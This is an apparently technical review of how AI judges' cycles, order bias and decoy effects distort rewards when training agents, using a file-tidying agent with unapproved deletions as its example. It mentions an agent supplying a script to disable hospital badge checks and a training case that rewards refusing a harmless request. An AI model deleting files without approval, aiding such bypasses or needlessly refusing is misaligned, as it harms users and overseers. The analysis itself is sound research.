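In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat cycles as random errors to remove before training. On RewardBench 2, a test of judges with human-checked labels, they measured the cycle incidence rate, which is the percentage of groups that contain at least one cycle. For groups of four answers, it ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If every judgment were a coin toss, the rate would be 62.5%, or a little less here because about 8% of the judgments were ties.

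A lower cycle rate doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts on Qwen3-32B, and the least accurate prompt (76.8%) had the fewest cycles (2.3%), while the most accurate (85.7%) had the most (6.7%). They explain that a cautious prompt produces more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that can contradict each other. Developers who choose a prompt for its low cycle rate might end up with a less accurate judge.

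Removing cycles would probably leave most of the judge's errors in place. If the judge made independent errors on 14% of pairs, about a third of groups of four would contain a cycle. Independent errors on just 2 to 3% of pairs would produce the measured rate of 6.7%. Most of the judge's errors must therefore fit some consistent ranking, so searching for cycles won't find them.

Liu and colleagues compute the reward in four steps:

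1. The judge compares every pair in the group. Each win becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and ties leave no arrow.
2. A quick procedure puts the answers in order. It moves any answer that has no losses to the front and any that has no wins to the back. When neither kind is left, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses, and then it starts again with the rest.
3. It deletes every arrow that points against this order.
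4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Training then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to get the advantage.

In the paper's illustration, five answers are ranked A to E from best to worst, and each beats every answer below it, except that E beats B. Counting wins ties B and C at two each, although B beat C. Deleting E's win over B restores B's lead. In theory, a wrong verdict between two distant answers conflicts with the verdicts on every answer ranked between them, so it appears in more cycles than a correct one. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and independent errors, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. However, the simulated judges produced cycles in at least 94% of groups, so they were much noisier than the real judges.

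They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with Qwen3-32B as the judge, five times for each type of reward. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts on which GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers.

| Reward | Score, with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Pointwise scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| Groupwise ranking | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Pairwise wins, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
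| Cycles broken at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Contradictory verdicts reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| One score per answer, fitted by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Contradictory verdicts deleted | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Deleting contradictory verdicts gained 1.3 points over counting wins. It also did better with all four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and by 0.6 points when the smaller Qwen3-8B was trained. The gain is consistent but small. The paper reports both 52.9 and 51.8 for what appears to be the same set-up, a difference almost as large as the 1.3-point gain. The least-squares fit did nearly as well without deleting anything. Switching from pointwise to pairwise judging made a bigger difference than any method of handling cycles.

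The method works badly on a single cycle of three trajectories. In the file-tidying example, each trajectory has one win and one loss, so the ordering procedure has no basis for choosing which to start with. If it happens to start with E, it removes A's win over E, and E, the run with four unapproved deletions, gets the highest reward. Counting wins would have given all three the same reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method separates errors from correct verdicts less well with only three answers, and that it can remove valid preferences when the intransitivity is genuine.

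### Training on the cycle itself

The rival approach doesn't look for a best trajectory. It looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing among trajectories, that no other policy beats on average. Munos and colleagues introduced this idea to language model training as Nash learning from human feedback, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, summarize as solving

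max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π is the policy in training, π′ is its strongest opponent, and P is the average chance that the judge prefers an output from π to one from π′. A solution exists even when every individual trajectory loses to some other trajectory. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time.

For the file-tidying judge, the solution is to produce B a third of the time, A a sixth, and E half. Against B, for example, this mixture wins 0.5 × 60% + 1/6 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 50% of comparisons, and it also breaks even against A and E. E gets the largest share because it beats B, which would otherwise dominate through its large margin over A. The mixture follows the judge's preferences but is poor for safety, since the agent deletes four files without approval in half its runs. If a fourth trajectory beat all three, the solution would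 be to produce that one every time, so the problem arises only when the agent has no such option.

*Back to Blackwell* extends the idea to judges that assess several criteria. Zhang and colleagues look for a policy that does well against its strongest opponent on whichever criterion suits that opponent best. They add a penalty that keeps the opponent close to a reference model, because an unrestricted opponent could make every policy look bad:

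max over π of min over k and π′ of [P_k(π beats π′) + β × KL(π′, π_ref)]

P_k is the win rate on criterion k, KL measures how far the opponent has moved from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, the best opponent can be written exactly as the reference model with extra weight on answers that tend to beat the current policy, so there is no need to train a second model. For each prompt, the algorithm finds the criterion on which the policy does worst and updates the policy to do better on it.

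Training on the worst criterion differs from setting a limit on deletions. Suppose the two criteria are progress and deletions, and the trajectory that is better on a criterion always wins on it. Against an unrestricted opponent, the best policy would produce B and E half the time each and never produce A, because only B is unbeaten on deletions and only E is unbeaten on progress.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on checklist verdicts from Qwen3-14B. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 49.2 with their method and 42.5 with an existing method that combines the checklist items into one weighted score. The adaptive opponent may not explain the whole gap, because the older method also scores each answer alone, while theirs compares pairs. When they replaced the adaptive opponent with the fixed reference model, the score was 47.6, so the adaptive opponent seems to have added about 1.6 points,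 or 0.6 after a correction for writing style. On AlpacaEval, it seems to have added about 4 points.

Huang and colleagues instead separate the two parts of a preference:

log-odds that i beats j = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. The second part is cyclic and averages to zero for each option, so it can't make any option better overall. In their model, c_ij comes from a list of numbers for each answer, combined so that swapping the two answers reverses its sign. For the file-tidying judge, with equal weight on each trajectory, B scores about 0.5 above A and E, which are nearly level, and the cyclic part is 0.88 for each step around the loop. The cyclic part is larger than any of the score differences, but a Bradley–Terry fit would hide this.

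They also prove that an earlier model, which had only the cyclic kind of term, cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Adding the separate score fixes this. Their training method starts with the scores and gradually adds the cyclic part, so that the agent learns broad differences in quality first. On RewardBench 2, adding the score to the earlier model improved accuracy by 1.23% with Gemma 2B as the base. Neither this split nor the search for an unbeaten policy separates real cycles from noise, so both will fit any noise in the judge's verdicts.

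### Choosing a response

How training should handle a cycle depends on whether the cycle persists. If it disappears or reverses when the comparisons are repeated in balanced order, it carries no information about what the developer wants, and training should average it out or delete it. Most cycles measured so far seem to be like this. If a cycle persists even when the judge considers a single criterion, such as the number of files deleted, the judge is making a systematic mistake, and a training objective that preserves the cycle would teach the agent that mistake.

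A stable cycle that appears only when the judge combines criteria reflects a real trade-off, and deleting one of its verdicts would hide a decision about how much progress justifies how much risk. Looking for an unbeaten policy makes sense if every trajectory in the cycle is acceptable, as with three good essays in different styles. In the file-tidying example, E is unacceptable because the agent deletes four files without approval, so the developer should rule it out before the judge compares anything. That leaves only A and B, which are too few to form a cycle.

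## Do these effects appear when judges compare agent trajectories?

Order can influence AI judges when they compare agent trajectories, but the published results don't show how often it changes the winner. In one training run by Agarwal and colleagues, the judge preferred the trajectory it read first in about 60% of comparisons. A later test on coding agents, in which the judge had read a separate review of each run, found almost no order effect on average. No published experiment appears to have added a decoy to a group of trajectories. Most studies of trajectory judges measure accuracy instead, and they find that judges often miss the kind of event a decoy effect would depend on, such as an unapproved deletion.

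### What sets trajectories apart

Trajectories can be much longer than the texts in most tests of order effects. In Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of trajectory comparisons by Wang and colleagues, trajectories for the hardest multi-turn planning tasks average about 6,500 tokens, including the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the longest has nearly 30,000. A judge has to read two trajectories to compare a pair, or eight to rank a group of eight.

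Trajectories also differ in more ways than options described only by a price and a quality rating. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) scores coding agents on the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, use of tools and how pleasant the agent is to work with. An attraction effect needs an option that clearly dominates the decoy. If these five qualities were independent, one of two random runs would beat the other on all five only 6% of the time. Dominance is probably more common than that, because the qualities tend to go together and two rollouts may be identical until one of them makes a mistake.

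*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that AI judges were much better at detecting needless repetition than unintended side effects in web-agent runs. It tested them on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs that Lù and colleagues published in 2025 with expert labels for success, side effects and repetition. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, were 84 to 90% for repetition and 27 to 34% for side effects. These figures are rough because only 19 of the runs had side effects, and the judges saw shortened reasoning and no screenshots. The gap may be partly because repetition leaves traces throughout a log, while a safety problem such as a side effect may take up a single line.

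A judge that misses a deletion can't be influenced by it, so poor detection could hide a decoy effect that better instructions might reveal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, a judge with 14 billion parameters flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. These flags didn't reflect the faults, because the judge's input was the same as for the fault-free runs, which it flagged just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Real logs are messier than those of a scripted support desk, but the comparison suggests that what a judge detects depends heavily on what it is given to read and told to check.

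A judge's verdict can also depend on where an event occurs in the run. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps, which people labelled as successes or failures. Six judging methods, each tried with five models, were right 76 to 91% of the time. The researchers then examined the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, most of these errors were successful runs that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted, for instance because they ignored the word "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether a decoy is worse than the target.

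These errors also seem to matter for training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. The agent's best success rate on the easier tasks was 55% with a rule-based checker, 45% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 43% with GPT-5.2 and 40% with Qwen. The judges' accuracy on these tasks was 92% for GPT-5-mini and 89% for the other two.

A log may not contain the evidence a judge needs, however carefully the judge reads it. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that only read the log with judges that could also search the web or inspect the files, database or application the agent had worked on. Across 516 labelled runs, access to tools raised F1 by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. Like the phone judges, these judges assessed one trajectory at a time, so the study did not test for order or decoy effects.

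### Accuracy on pairs

Plan-RewardBench, published in April 2026, does test comparisons, using 1,171 pairs of trajectories from tasks on planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and coping when the available tools can't help. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by several models. The researchers made the rest by inserting faults, such as a dropped constraint or a false claim to have used a tool, or by making small edits to good runs. AI judges scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, and another AI check had to confirm which trajectory in each pair was better. In a sample of 291 pairs, two people largely agreed with each other about the better trajectory, especially on safety.

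The table gives the accuracy of some of the judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The overall figure is an average across seven categories, including the two shown.

| Judge | Overall | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Safety refusal (51 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (pointwise reward model) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
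| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 47.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 66.8% | 64.7% | 40.7% |

The best overall accuracy was just under 70%, where guessing would score 50%. On safety refusal, the general-purpose AI judges ranged from 41% for Qwen3-30B to 85% for GPT-5. With only 51 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points for scores near 50% and 10 points for GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst judges is too large to be sampling error alone, but 41% is consistent with guessing. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because the closely related GPT-5.1 helped produce the labels.

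Length could explain some of the poor safety results. In the safety pairs, the better trajectory averaged 1,219 tokens and the worse one 2,233, presumably because refusing takes fewer words than complying. In the other six categories, the better and worse trajectories had nearly equal average lengths. A judge that favours longer trajectories would do badly on the safety pairs even if it recognised every unsafe act.

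Wang and colleagues also describe judges that overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long and otherwise helpful run. In one pair from the benchmark, the agent had spent several turns helping a hospital team with a technical crisis when the user asked for a script to disable a badge check on the hospital's tablets. In one trajectory the agent refused, and in the other it supplied the script. The two were identical up to that point, so the earlier help should not have affected the comparison. A judge that assesses each run as a whole may treat both agents as very helpful and count the refusal as unhelpful.

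This seems to conflict with the phone judges' reliance on the last screenshot, but those judges were checking whether a task was complete, while this one had to let a single late act outweigh everything before it. Neither result supports a general rule that judges give too much or too little weight to the end of a run.

Judges also mistakenly rewarded agents for apparent effort, such as calling tools that the task didn't need or retrying a failed call without changing anything. A third rollout with very few tool calls could make the other two look more diligent, so a decoy might influence the judge through a feature unrelated to quality.

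Accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than chance. Pairwise judges declined the most, probably because they had to read both trajectories at once. Few pairs can have been this long, since the longest single trajectory had fewer than 30,000 tokens and most categories had none above 18,000. The drop is therefore a reason for caution with very long logs, but there are too few cases to establish a threshold. The number of turns had a much smaller effect. AI judges were right 60% of the time on runs of up to 5 turns, 72% on runs of 16 to 20, and 66% on runs of more than 30.

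### What an average over both orders hides

Wang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the judge's accuracy. This keeps a preference for one slot from systematically raising or lowering the score, but the average doesn't show the flip rate, which is how often the judge picks a different trajectory when the order is swapped. Since a flipped pair counts as half right, a judge that always picks the first trajectory scores exactly 50%, the same as a judge that guesses scores on average.

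If there are no ties, accuracy is

a = c + f / 2

where c is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and f is the flip rate. An accuracy of 70% could come from a judge that never flips and is consistently wrong on 30% of pairs. It could also come from one that is right in both orders on 40% of pairs and flips on the other 60%. In general, the flip rate can be as high as twice the error rate when accuracy is above 50%. On the safety pairs, this allows flip rates of up to 30% for GPT-5, 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% for Qwen-Plus.

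These are upper limits, not estimates. Whether an error flips with the order matters for training, because a developer who judges each pair in both orders can detect a flip and discard the verdict, but can't tell a consistent error from a correct verdict. The benchmark's raw verdicts would show which kind of error is more common.

### The swap test on coding agents

AgentLens, released in July 2026, includes a direct test of order effects. Podivilov and colleagues had agents carry out 16 programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one patient and one irritable. A judge then compared two agents' trajectories on one quality at a time. Its average score can range from −1 to 1, and a positive score favours the trajectory shown second.

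Let s(A, B) be the score when A comes first, and s(B, A) the score when B does. If order has no influence, swapping the trajectories only changes the sign. The researchers therefore split the scores into two parts:

effect = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

residual = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2

The effect is B's advantage over A, and the residual is the advantage of coming second. The table shows four of the ten results.

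| Quality judged | Agents compared (A and B) | Residual | Effect | Score with A first | Score with B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End result | Two sets of runs by GLM-5.1 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Following instructions | Two sets of runs by GLM-5.1 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| End result | Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 | −0.02 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.35 |
| Tool use | Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 | −0.03 | −0.44 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

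No residual was larger than 0.04 in either direction. Opus beat Haiku on all five qualities in both orders, and even the two sets of runs by GLM-5.1 showed a consistent difference in end results. This is good evidence that order didn't distort the average comparison between these agents.

The judge had more help than most judges do. Before comparing two runs, it read a separate review of each, and the prompt told it to rely mainly on those reviews. The prompt for avoidable mistakes also told it to reason the same way in either order and to add up each agent's mistakes, with 1 point for a minor one, 3 for a medium one and 7 for a serious one, doubled if the mistake was repeated. A difference of 3 points or less counted as a tie. In the file-tidying example, if the judge rated A's single deletion as medium and the runs were otherwise equal, it would have to call them tied. Such a rule can make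 a judge more consistent by making it ignore small but important differences.

Podivilov and colleagues did not run the same comparison without the reviews, so their test doesn't measure how much the reviews helped. Their result also can't be compared directly with Agarwal and colleagues' 60%, because the judge in that study had no such reviews.

### Why small averages can hide many flips

The published residuals are averages over many pairs, so opposite biases can cancel. Suppose a judge compares 32 pairs of equally good runs. In half the pairs it gives the run shown first an advantage of 0.4, and in the other half it gives the run shown second the same advantage. The average residual is zero, yet all 32 winners change when the order is reversed. Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position can change with the quality of the options, so the direction of the bias can easily differ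 between pairs.

Results on text show the same pattern:

- In the SummEval test by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no slot bias on average. It still chose whichever summary came first for 38 pairs and whichever came second for 68.
- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judges to compare answers to 29 questions many times. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 questions, which is close to an even split. Yet 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant slot bias for both judges.
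- KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, measured a difference of only 7 percentage points between the two orders in how often a small Qwen model picked the better English answer. The verdicts on 37% of the pairs nevertheless changed when the order did.

In AgentLens, similar averages also hid disagreement, though between judges rather than between orders. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of runs, with one run in each pair from each model's agent. Their average scores differed by only about 4% of the full range, but they picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge picked the agent based on its own model, and in 5%, each picked the other's.

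An average residual near zero may be good enough for a benchmark that ranks agents. In training, however, each verdict affects a particular rollout, and an opposite mistake on another task does not undo a mistaken reward. Researchers who run a swap test on trajectories should therefore publish the flip rate and the number of ties as well as the average.

BabelJudge also describes how to build test pairs in which the better item is known. KC starts with a good answer and damages it, for example by changing a number or removing sentences, so the original should always win. For trajectories, he defines nine kinds of damage, including a wrong argument in a tool call, an invented tool call, a missing step and an altered tool result. Another kind adds redundant steps to test whether the judge prefers longer runs. The paper reports no results for trajectories. The same technique could produce decoys,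 because a damaged copy of a run is worse than the original but not necessarily worse than the competing run.

### Several trajectories in one prompt

Putting many trajectories in one prompt can make the judge's assessment of one depend on the others. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, when trying to find the first wrong step in solutions to maths problems without human labels. They marked every step before a proposed error as correct and the error itself as incorrect, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those marks. They placed about 13 solutions in a row, so the model read the earlier solutions and their marks before it reached the later ones.

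The combined score could become far too high when every solution had the same label. In one bad case, the model marked the first step of every solution as wrong, and in another it marked every solution as error-free, whatever mistakes the solutions contained. It had apparently learned to base each label on the earlier ones. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch receives these two extreme labels, with longer solutions counting for more.

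The earlier labels pulled the later ones towards them. This is not an attraction effect, because no solution gained from being better than another. A judge that writes scores for eight rollouts one after another could make a similar error, with a first score of 0.9 raising the second. But a model trained on the joint score and then applied to one solution at a time beat the untrained base model by 8 to 14 points of F1 on four sets of maths problems, so the other solutions evidently supplied useful context as well as a misleading pattern.

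In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), a judge received up to 29 attempts at a visual puzzle in one prompt. The attempts included the solver's reasoning and sometimes its code and test results, and the prompts were 30,000 to 80,000 tokens long. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each picked two answers, and a points system combined their choices. This method solved seven more test items than a majority vote among the attempts, so reading many traces together can be worthwhile.

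However, the attempts were always in the same order, and Land acknowledges that he did not measure the effect. Running three judges doesn't help, because a preference for early attempts would influence all three in the same way and might lead them to agree strongly on the wrong answer. The prompt also listed attempts with identical answers separately, so a similarity effect could divide a judge's support among them.

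In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues also had judges choose one of four trajectories from a tool-using agent, then scored the chosen trajectories with another benchmark's official tests. Random selection scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5. The experiment measured only the quality of the chosen trajectories. To test for a menu effect, the researchers would have had to remove a losing trajectory and ask the judge again.

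The closest published result to a decoy test with agents is about choices the agents make themselves. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), a language model chose routes for simulated travellers. One toll road was slower and more expensive than another. Few travellers used it, but its presence shifted traffic towards the better toll road, and the model's written reasoning often compared those two roads first. The model had a travel time and a toll for each road, so the task was more like the experiments on products than like reading logs.

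### The missing experiment

A decoy test on trajectories could use the file-tidying example with real logs. Suppose an agent has to move 20 misplaced files in a repository without deleting anything unless the user approves. In the original example, A deletes one file and B deletes none, so a decoy that deletes more than B must delete at least one file, and A would then dominate it too. A better version would have A tidy 18 files with three unapproved deletions and B tidy 14 with one, so that a decoy can have two.

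The judge would see A and B alone, and then with one of six other runs:

| Third trajectory | Files tidied | Unapproved deletions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy near A | 16 | 4 | Worse than A on both measures, but not worse than B on both |
| Decoy near B | 12 | 2 | Worse than B on both measures, but not worse than A on both |
| Placebo for the decoys | 12 | 4 | Worse than both A and B |
| Near-copy of A | 18 | 3 | Same steps as A in different words |
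| Near-copy of B | 14 | 1 | Same steps as B in different words |
| Placebo for the near-copies | 16 | 2 | Midway between A and B |

An attraction effect would raise A's odds against B when the decoy near A replaces its placebo, and lower them when the decoy near B replaces its own. A similarity effect would do the opposite and could hide the attraction effect. The near-copies are therefore a separate test for the similarity effect, because neither A nor B clearly beats its own copy.

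The placebos, which Bakshi and colleagues used with chatbot answers, also address the objection that a third run can carry real information. If the judge could infer from the four deletions in the decoy near A that the instructions were unclear, it could infer the same from that decoy's placebo, which also makes four deletions. The placebo for the near-copies should be about as strong as they are, which the researcher can check by having the judge compare it with A and B.

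The logs should come from an agent working in a test environment. The researcher could change some steps and rerun the rest, so that later tool results and the final state of the repository match the edits. Where A moves a file, the decoy might open it and leave it in place, which keeps the logs about equally long. The prompt should leave out the totals in the table. A second version of the experiment would include them, to test whether numbers make the attraction effect more likely in AI judges, as they seem to in people.

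The judge should first compare each decoy with A and B in pairs. If A doesn't almost always beat the decoy meant to favor it, the judge isn't reliably detecting that the decoy is worse, and a null result would be weak evidence against a decoy effect. Each trio should then appear equally often in all six orders, with a new call for every judgment and enough randomness for weak preferences to show. The researcher should also report results for each order, since a decoy might shift choices only when it appears next to its target.

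### How many judgments it would take

The number of judgments depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To compare two menus with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments per menu. Here p₁ and p₂ are A's shares of the choices that go to either A or B. Choices of the third run don't count towards n, so the near-copies will need more calls than the decoys.

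For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 384, so about 390 judgments per menu would be enough. A shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Bakshi and colleagues found a pooled similarity effect of 0.10 in log-odds. An effect that small would move A's share only from 50% to 52.5%, and detecting it would take about 6,300 judgments per menu.

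Comparing the two decoys directly makes the test more sensitive. If the decoy near A raises A's share to 55% and the decoy near B lowers it to 45%, the difference is 10 points, and about 390 judgments per menu are again enough. The placebo is still needed to tell whether both decoys had an effect or only one.

These figures assume independent judgments. A researcher could make 390 calls about a single trio, but the result would apply only to those three logs. It would be better to make the 390 calls on 65 different tasks, judging each once in each of the six orders. But judgments on the same task tend to agree, so they carry less information than judgments on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number doubles to about 780 judgments on 130 tasks. Comparing the menus within each task would recover some of the lost information, because A and B are the same in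 both menus.

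## How would order and decoy effects reach a trained agent?

If developers randomize the order of trajectories, an order effect reaches the agent mostly as noise, so the training signal is weaker but still correct on average. The effect becomes a systematic error when a trajectory's position depends on which agent produced it or on what the agent did. Shuffling does not remove a decoy effect, because a decoy helps a particular kind of behaviour wherever the decoy appears in the prompt. These conclusions come mostly from the arithmetic of training, and no published experiment appears to have traced either effect from an AI judge's verdicts to unsafe behaviour in an agent.

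### What a reward model learns from shuffled pairs

A reward model trained on pairs learns to predict how often one trajectory beats another. Suppose the judge has a slot bias b, and trajectory A is truly better than B by d. If each comes first half the time, A's win rate is

w = ½ [sigmoid(d + b) + sigmoid(d − b)]

The reward model gives each trajectory one score and has no information about slots, so it sets the difference between the two scores to the log-odds of w. This works out as

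learned gap = d + log [(cosh b + e^d) / (1 + e^d cosh b)]

In the table, the favoured slot wins 73% of comparisons between equally good trajectories when b = 1 and 95% when b = 3.

| True gap d | Learned gap, b = 1 | Learned gap, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.86 |

The learned gap always has the right sign, but small gaps shrink by the largest proportion. When the true gap is near zero, the reward model learns a fraction 2 / (1 + cosh b) of it, where b is the slot bias. That fraction is 79% for b = 1 and 18% for b = 3. A large gap shrinks by at most log(cosh b), which is 0.43 for b = 1 and 2.31 for b = 3. In the file-tidying example, a strong slot bias would therefore do the most damage when the judge has to weigh one deletion against a little extra progress, and the least when one run is obviously much worse.

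Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every gap between rewards shrank by the same factor, this division would restore the gaps. But the reward model's errors don't shrink with the gaps, so dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the errors larger.

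A mild bias has little effect on what a reward model learns. If the 60% preference for the first slot that Agarwal and colleagues measured came entirely from equally good pairs, the bias b would be 0.41, and a reward model trained on the verdicts would learn 96% of a small gap. If the pairs differed in quality, b would have to be larger to produce the same 60%. For example, if the better trajectory would typically win 88% of unbiased comparisons, b would be about 0.9 and the reward model would learn 82% of a small gap.

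### When one verdict decides the update

Agarwal and colleagues use a judge's comparisons directly to reward their agent, without training a reward model. The agent produces four rollouts of each task, and the judge compares each of the six pairs once, in random order. A rollout earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and further terms reward correct formatting and penalize length. The researchers point out that random order keeps order bias from favouring any trajectory on average, but adds noise to the reward.

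In one of their training examples, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. One rollout refused, one found and read a relevant file, and two answered from general knowledge. The answer based on the file scored 2.5 points, the refusal 2, and the other two 1 and 0.5. If the formatting and length terms are equal, the refusal has an advantage of +0.63, so training makes the agent more likely to refuse this harmless request. If the refusal had lost to the answer that scored 1 point, the two would have swapped scores, and the refusal's advantage would have been −0.63. The judge compared that pair only once, so an order effect could determine whether training encourages or discourages the refusal.

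Each decisive verdict also has more effect on the update as training goes on. The judge called about half of all pairs equal at the start and about three-quarters by step 50, which leaves an average of 1.5 decisive verdicts among the six pairs in a group. If only one pair is decisive, the winner scores 2, the loser 1 and the other two rollouts 1.5. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1.41, −1.41 and 0. That is a large update for a group in which the judge found almost no differences, and if the judge picks by position when it can't separate two rollouts, the update is mostly noise.

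*Ordinal Credit Assignment* analyzes a judge that, with probability β, picks the first item regardless of merit. It proves that this bias doesn't change the average direction of training, provided the order doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The bias does shrink the average signal to 1 − β of its size, because a verdict based only on position carries no information about quality.

The same study tested this on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Artificial errors flipped about 25% of the comparison results. The final score was 262 without errors, 250 with position errors, and 70 with errors spread evenly over all comparisons. With a critic, a second model that predicts each comparison from the states of the two spacecraft, the score stayed near 260 in every condition.

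The gap between 250 and 70 is larger than the theory explains. If the simulation had randomized the order independently for each comparison, position errors would look the same as evenly spread errors on any pair with a real difference. The milder result presumably depends on how the simulation assigned the slots, so it is weak evidence that order effects are harmless in general.

### When the slot depends on the source

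Suppose a developer compares a new version of an agent with the old one and always shows the new one first. The new agent's win rate is then sigmoid(d + b), where d is its true advantage and b is the bonus for being shown first, and the reward model learns a gap of d + b instead of d. If the new agent's trajectory is worse by 0.5 and b = 1, it wins sigmoid(0.5) = 62% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the worse trajectory higher. More comparisons in the same order make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. Because the reward model's input doesn't include the order, the model will attribute the bonus to whatever distinguishes the new agent's trajectories, which could be their phrasing or the files they delete.

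Order bias can be large enough to matter in training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers moved the score of RRM-7B, a model that compares two answers, by 46.2 points on one test. The paper's own training setup randomizes the order when collecting rewards.

A developer could also accidentally violate the proof's condition that order must not depend on the agent's actions. For example, if a program lists rollouts in the order they finish, refusals will tend to come first, because refusing usually takes less time than doing the task. A judge that favours the first slot would then favour refusals, and one that favours the last slot would favour long runs. This example is hypothetical, but a developer can easily check for the problem.

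A fixed order can also be harmless. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing each rollout with a reference answer, in an order fixed separately for each prompt. Every rollout in a group got the same bias, so the bias cancelled when GRPO subtracted the group's mean reward. The cancellation is exact only if rewards are expressed as log-odds. If they are win rates, a strong bias can shrink the differences between rollouts. For example, if b = 3 and the rollout comes first, a rollout equal to the reference wins 95% of the time and one that is better by 1 in log-odds wins 98%. Without the bias, they would win 50% and 73% of the time.

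The Beam developers' reward model preferred long answers, so they also subtracted a penalty for length. An agent can learn to write longer answers, but it has no control over its position in a randomly ordered prompt. A decoy effect is more like the preference for length than like an order effect, because it rewards something about the agent's behaviour.

### How a decoy changes the update

Suppose a judge ranks groups of four rollouts in the file-tidying example. Each group contains A, B, a much worse run called F, and either P or the decoy D. P is clearly worse than both A and B, while D is clearly worse than A but not B. Suppose also that the judge ranks B first in the group with P, but an attraction effect leads it to rank A first in the group with D.

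A common formula gives the trajectory ranked k-th out of N a reward of 1 − (k − 1) / (N − 1). For four trajectories, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Subtracting their mean (0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.373) gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

| Trajectory | Task finished | Unapproved deletions | Advantage in the group with P | Advantage in the group with D |
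|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| B | 70% | 0 | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| P or D | 60% (P), 80% (D) | 2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| F | 20% | 3 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Both groups contain the same trajectories A and B, but the decoy triples A's advantage and cuts B's by two-thirds. GRPO normally applies a trajectory's advantage to every step in it, so the deletion in A gets the same advantage as the steps that moved files correctly.

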